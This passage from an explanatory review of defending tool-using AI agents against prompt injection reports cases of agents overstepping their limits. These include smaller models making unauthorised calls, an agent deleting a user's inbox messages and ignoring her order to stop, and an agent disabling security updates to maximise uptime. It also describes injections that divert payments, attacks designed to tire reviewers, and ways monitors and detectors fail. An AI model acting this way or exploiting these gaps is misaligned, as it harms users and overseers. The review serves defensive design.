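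Marked text combined with a detector stopped every attack on the larger model, which was better than the monitor did, and the projected attack success rate after ten attempts was still zero. This contradicted the researchers' assumption that, with enough repeated attempts, every attack would get past prompt-level defences. However, the attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues have shown that detectors with near-perfect results on fixed attacks can fail badly against adaptive ones. The monitor's result is more likely to hold up because the monitor doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

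The monitor did not make the agents less useful. The larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without it. The smaller model completed 50% without it and 71% with it, because without a monitor it made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of ordinary runs. These figures rest on only 78 runs each. The monitor's permissions also exactly matched the scoring program's definition of an authorised action, an advantage a real monitor would lack. As the paper acknowledges, this match partly explains the monitor's near-perfect score on most tasks. The tests did not include frontier models.

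### Simulated results

The paper's other results come from a simulation in which the researchers set how often the model obeys, how often a reviewer misses an attack and how reliably labels survive. With a fully compromised model, every prompt-level defence failed in every run. The task-bound monitor let an attack through in 23% of runs but allowed no severe action. Harm averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding human review of calls made after the agent had read untrusted text lowered the average to 0.26.

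Human review without a monitor did far worse. A compromised model could keep requesting approval until the reviewer made a mistake, and it eventually got a severe action through in every run. Limiting the model to one approval request per run reduced the share of runs with a severe action to 17.3%. This follows almost automatically from the assumption that a reviewer has some chance of missing each request. The result is a good reason to limit requests, but it doesn't show how often real reviewers make mistakes.

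### What a sound monitor lets through

A monitor can check that a report goes to the right folder, but it usually can't check that the contents are true. The status report in the real-model tests is one example, and a permitted email with a link to a fraudulent website is another. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case. A hostile email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent then sends that summary to the right person, as planned.

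The accounts assistant could tell a supplier the wrong payment date or add a harmful link to a reply. The company can close some of these gaps by limiting what the assistant may write. For example, a payment confirmation could be a fixed template, with no free text or links, that ordinary code fills in with the date and amount from the database. This works for routine answers, but a supplier who disputes a bill needs a reply that a template can't provide, and only a reader who knows the facts can tell whether that reply is correct.

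### Incomplete and careless rules

A rule that allows payments only to accounts already on file will block payment of every new supplier's first invoice. If the monitor blocks any action that the rules don't explicitly allow, each missing rule stops some legitimate work, and staff will soon want exceptions. Attackers can exploit missing rules if the monitor instead allows everything that isn't forbidden. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, average harm with a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when a fifth of the rules were missing, and to 3.21 when two fifths were.

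Rules can also be complete but badly implemented. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 working variants of their attacks directly against the monitors' code, without a model. The list of allowed tools would have let 27 through, the simple argument checks 18, the strict argument checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. The simple and strict checks had performed about equally well with real models only because those models didn't vary how they wrote the arguments. A test with fixed attacks would therefore have missed the difference.

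Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had created a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules in auto mode.

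*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a system that applies plain-language rules, such as "never delete anything", to whatever tools an agent has. A model decides which tools each rule covers. In a test, the system failed to block 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concludes that the system isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

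Many organisations would first have to write down their rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent benchmarks and found that 85% state no requirement precise enough to verify. An accounts department is better off than most, since it probably already has written limits on who may approve which payments.

### Enforcement in products

The large developers combine fixed rules with checks by other models. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) gives Google's guidance for agents that can issue refunds or modify databases. A gateway between the agent and the company's systems applies fixed checks, including transaction limits (Help Net Security, *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*). If someone persuades the agent to issue a $10,000 refund, the gateway can still block it. Google also recommends automated tests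 of these checks after every change to the prompt or model.

The policy engine in Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform applies a more flexible check, comparing proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Plain language needs interpretation, so the engine presumably relies on a model and can't offer the kind of guarantee that a transaction limit does.

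OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has fixed rules, several approval modes and a sandbox in the operating system, as Yan describes. In the Visual Studio Code editor, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot Chat runs read-only calls automatically and asks the user about the rest. Claude Code also supports fixed rules and a sandbox, but since August its default on most plans has been auto mode, in which a classifier judges the calls that the rules haven't settled. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

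That trade-off makes sense for a coding agent that may need almost any command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, since a classifier can't remove the risk. For the accounts assistant, which has three connections and one dangerous function, fixed rules would take little maintenance.

### What people approve

An approval step has to be built into the program. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

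The approval should cover only the exact action, as in Dongol's example of the approved message. Here that means a specific sum to a specific account, so that an injection can't use the approval for anything else. These details also give the employee something to check, but that only helps if the employee reads them, and the measured evidence on whether employees do is discouraging.

In the largest experiment, reported by Anthropic, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers were not protecting their own work.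 Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who approve quickly see more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the low refusal rate, since most testers approved the command even early in a session.

People did better in Yan's study, in which 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

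Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep them alert. Some of the seven actions may also have seemed welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. The 59.6% therefore doesn't measure attention alone. Neither study tested a payment that an attacker had designed to look routine.

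Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants in this group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Recruitment for this group continued after the others had closed, so the groups are not fully comparable. Even so, letting staff write their own rules is not enough reason to expect better protection.

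Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip the review when they are short of time.

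Attackers may learn to exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts show the data's labels and origin, because an attacker can't change these. For a payment, the employee could see that the account number came from an email and doesn't match the one on file.

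It may also help to ask users for approval less often, with each request covering a larger decision. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans they are shown. Many of those rejections probably concern a plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. The accounts assistant could use fixed rules to pay small, matching invoices automatically and list the rest for approval each afternoon, with those involving new or changed accounts at the top.

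## The case for treating the model as untrusted in critical systems

A component is untrusted if the system's security doesn't depend on its output, so the system stays safe however that component behaves. Several government agencies now recommend treating language models in roughly this way, at least where a mistake could do serious damage. Their guidance contains hardly any measurements, but it records the judgement of people who deal with real intrusions, some of which presumably never become public. Their experience makes the guidance worth taking seriously, though the reasons behind it still need checking.

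### What the security agencies advise

In his December 2025 post on prompt injection, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. He argues that they can't fix a language model this way, so they should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. He wants them to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do, rather than just on keeping hostile text away from the model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

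He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After opening a supplier's email, the accounts assistant could tell the supplier about its own invoices, but it couldn't look up anyone else's or make a payment. A separate process would have to start the payment. This is stricter than least privilege, which would let the assistant keep its payment token.

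The post is a signed blog entry, and its author explicitly presents some of these points as his own opinion. It also links to the study by Nasr and colleagues and the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, so it is partly an interpretation of the same research rather than independent confirmation.

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The guidance advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

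One of the document's invented scenarios closely resembles the accounts assistant. An organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually start relying on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs look like those of a trusted agent doing its job.

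In this scenario the attacker gets in through a tool, so filtering the vendors' emails would have made no difference. A limit in the payment system would have reduced the loss however the attacker got in.

In addition to fixed rules, the Five Eyes agencies recommend filters for prompt injection and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. They warn that static permission checks often miss the context of a decision, and that checking only at start-up lets an attacker use a permission that should have expired. They therefore recommend checking every request when it arrives. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action.

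In this document, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, yet many of the controls they recommend are for high-impact ones, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. The agencies probably expect organisations to go further than advised, and they acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

The advice for industrial plants is stricter. Operational technology (OT) is computing that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. Nine agencies from seven countries state in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments."

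The agencies give this advice because models are unreliable, including in their tendency to make up plausible but false information. They list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk, so the advice would still apply if someone solved prompt injection. "Safety" here means only the physical safety of people and property, so the advice doesn't cover every decision in a plant. For active control more generally, the agencies, whose guidance is all voluntary, advise limiting what AI does without a human in the loop and keeping a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which then needs no permanent connection into the plant's network.

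### NIST and the financial regulators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had described the same approach earlier. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025) discusses designing a system on the assumption that the model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people can reach it. NIST presents this as one option among several, and deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use AI at all. A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December.

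Detailed NIST controls for agents will take longer. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated in October, still lists agents only as proposed use cases. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September.) The publication plan that NIST (2026) released in January puts the volume on agents last in a series due for completion in 2027. Meanwhile, NIST and two other US agencies recommend least privilege and strict lists of permitted network connections in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents.

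Some financial regulators are more willing to let agents act. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has proposed a framework, SAFR, that would let agents make routine payments within predefined mandates, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. Checkpoints verify and record each proposed action before the agent executes it, Family Wealth Report explains. MAS has also issued guidelines on AI risk that cover agents at all financial institutions and take effect in October 2027, Digital Policy Alert reports. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, describes similar international advice that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person.

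Under a literal reading of the Five Eyes guidance, the accounts assistant would lose its payment token, since few companies would call access to their current account low-risk. The Singapore framework would allow the assistant to make payments. The two are compatible if limits on the assistant make the task low-risk, such as a cap of £1,000 a day and a rule that it can only pay accounts on file. The Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't specify whether to do so before or after adding the limits.

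The agreement among the security agencies is weaker evidence than the number of signatories suggests, because all six agencies that wrote the Five Eyes guidance also signed the OT document. Security agencies also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for a breach they failed to warn about but rarely for the hours a company loses by being too careful.

### The argument in four steps

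The official advice and the research together suggest an argument like this:

1. A model can issue any tool call it has access to, either because an attacker makes it do so or because it goes wrong by itself.
2. No prompt-level defence puts a reliable upper limit on how often this happens.
3. In a critical system, a single wrong call may be intolerable or irreversible.
4. The safety of a critical system must therefore not depend on the model's output.

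The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each of them is open to dispute.

### Can a model really issue any call?

A sceptic could object that good training limits what a model will do. There may be calls that a particular model has never made in any test, and perhaps never would.

NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to attack. But the result doesn't show that an attacker can find that prompt, or that it would fit in a supplier's email. NIST also points out that testing can still make an attack harder than most attackers are able or willing to attempt.

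Nobody has proved that an attacker can get any given model to make any call. It is still a reasonable design assumption, because nobody can list the calls a model will never make. A company can, however, list the calls the model has access to. If the accounts assistant has no function for changing bank details, no email can make it call one.

The premise also holds when there is no attacker. In a request for information about agent security, published in the Federal Register (2026), NIST lists uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective as a risk alongside prompt injection. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The gym and Medicare agents showed that such overreach is not just hypothetical.

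### Models are becoming much harder to fool

Attack success rates against the newest models are below 1% per attempt in some settings and may well keep falling. If they fell to one in a million, complaining that nobody had proved a limit would seem pedantic.

The difficulty is in establishing such a rate. Suppose testers make $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the 95% confidence level, satisfies

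$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that attacks succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success, and to show a rate below one in 100,000 they need about 300,000. The result applies only to the version of the model they tested and to attacks like the ones they tried, and an attacker can try other kinds.

Showing by testing that an agent is safe enough is even harder in an industrial plant. If an agent adjusts the temperature setpoint of a chemical reactor (the temperature the controller tries to maintain) 1,000 times a day, and the owner will accept one dangerous adjustment in a hundred years, the acceptable rate is one in 36.5 million. Demonstrating that rate would take about 110 million test adjustments without a dangerous one, even with no attackers. A rule in the controller that refuses any setpoint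 above a fixed temperature is much easier to check, because an engineer can read the code and try values on either side of the limit.

If someone built a model that provably kept instructions and data apart, the proof could replace all this testing, and the premise would be false for the injection half of the problem. That may happen, but NIST reports that formal verification, which provides strong assurance in fields such as avionics and cryptography, is so expensive that people use it mainly where regulations demand it. NIST adds that it needs more research before it can handle models of today's size.

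Better models still reduce expected losses and the burden on the other safeguards. So far, however, they don't provide a number that the reactor's owner could rely on.

### Engineers accept small failure rates elsewhere

Engineers build safe plants from valves that stick and sensors that drift, so it would be inconsistent to demand perfection only of a language model. The code that enforces limits isn't perfect either. Even the strictest monitor that Aljumaily and colleagues tested let some attacks through.

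It is fair to criticise a demand for zero risk, but engineers can accept unreliable parts because they know something about how those parts fail. A valve doesn't stick more often because someone would profit from it, whereas an attacker looks for the conditions in which a model fails and recreates them. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to what will happen under attack.

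Engineers also combine parts that fail independently. A model and a detector that read the same email don't fail independently, because one text can fool both. Suppose each misses one attack in a thousand, but the detector misses half of the attacks that fool the model. Together they fail once in 2,000 attacks, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. NIST warns that detectors based on language models may have failures correlated with those of the models they monitor. A bank's transfer limit is a better second safeguard because the email's wording can't affect it.

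The comparison with valves works better for an agent's own mistakes. When there is no attacker, a company can reasonably measure how often an agent gets an invoice wrong and budget for it, as long as it measures again when the model or the work changes.

### Employees can be fooled too

Companies let accounts staff use the bank account even though fraudsters deceive them with forged invoices and fake messages from executives. An agent that is no easier to deceive than those staff should arguably have the same access.

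However, many companies don't rely on the clerk's judgement alone. They cap what one person can pay and require a second signature for large sums. So the comparison is a good argument for giving the agent the same limits as the clerk, as well as the same access.

Comparing an agent to a human clerk leaves out some differences. A text that fools one model may work at every company that uses that model. The agent may handle thousands of emails in the time a clerk needs for a few dozen. A clerk who has received two strange requests from the same supplier will probably be wary of the third, whereas an agent that starts each session afresh has no memory of the first two. The Five Eyes agencies note that controls designed for people don't always work for agents.

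The objection does succeed against anyone who wants an agent to be impossible to deceive before it gets any access. A company could become safer by replacing an easily deceived clerk with a model that is harder to deceive, if the same limits stay in place. The objection is also a useful reminder that human approval is no guarantee, since testers approved a dangerous command.

### Many wrong calls are tolerable

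Even in a power station, most tool calls are not critical. Reading a temperature or drafting a maintenance request can do little harm by itself. Other mistakes are reversible, such as deleting a file that staff can restore from a backup.

This objection narrows the argument considerably, because the third premise is true of only some calls in a system labelled critical. Where a wrong call does little harm and can be reversed, the company can do an ordinary calculation of expected losses.

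Sorting calls into harmless and dangerous ones is difficult, though, because calls that are harmless individually can together cause a leak, which nobody can reverse. Even a reversible mistake must be noticed in time to be reversed. In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it deletes them. Deleting logs does no direct damage, but it removes evidence that staff would need to discover other problems. The agencies recommend keeping agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

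### Rules are rigid and can't judge content

People use agents because they can handle requests that nobody foresaw, and strict rules take away some of that ability. The loss can be large, as with the banking tasks that FIDES could no longer complete.

However, much of an agent's flexibility is in how it interprets text, which rules about actions don't restrict. The accounts assistant can still understand a rambling email in any language, even if it can only pay invoices that are due, to accounts on file. A general-purpose agent loses much more under such rules, and a company can't have both that kind of freedom and a security guarantee. For now, the Five Eyes agencies want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

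The objection that rules can't judge content is correct and has no complete answer. A reactor's controller can reject a dangerous temperature, but a setpoint within the permitted range may still ruin the batch.

Taking away a model's power to act is not enough by itself, because a model with no tools can still affect safety if people believe what it writes. The OT guidance warns that false information could lead operators to run equipment in unsafe conditions, and that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to manage without it. People who act on a model's advice therefore need a way to check it without asking the model. The guidance suggests training staff to compare AI output with something else, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

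### Three different decisions

The principle that "safety must not depend on the model's output" is compatible with three quite different decisions, though it is sometimes taken to mean that companies should keep AI out of important systems. The official documents contain support for each of the three.

One option is not to use the model at all. This makes sense for the reactor's setpoint if a wrong value could injure someone and only the model's good behaviour would prevent it. Conventional controllers already do this work, and the OT guidance tells operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI. But if an independent safety system keeps the temperature within bounds whatever the setpoint, a model could perhaps adjust the setpoint within those bounds to save energy, though the agencies would still want a person involved.

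Another option is to use the model without giving it power to act. If a supplier disputes a bill, the accounts assistant can draft a reply for an employee to check and send. The OT guidance describes an industrial equivalent, a system that has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to service equipment. This approach works best when the person reviewing the output knows the facts and would notice a mistake. It fails if employees send drafts without reading them. The model must also have no means of acting, so it can't have even a tool that loads web addresses.

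The remaining option is to let the model act within enforced limits. For routine payments, suppose the bank's software caps the assistant's transfers at £1,000 a day, and an accountant compares all payments with the invoices once a week. The company can then lose at most £7,000 through these transfers before the accountant checks them, whichever model it uses and whatever the emails contain. No prompt-level defence provides such a limit. Refused transfers are also useful, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and David C points out that failed tool calls can therefore reveal an attempt early.

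An agent can move from one of these arrangements to another without anyone deciding that it should. An assistant that only drafts emails can start sending them once somebody connects it to the outgoing mail server, even though the model and its prompt stay the same. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out what it expects of firms that develop or deploy agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. The organisation in the procurement scenario checked its agent's permissions only at deployment. A company would do better to repeat the check every time someone adds a tool.
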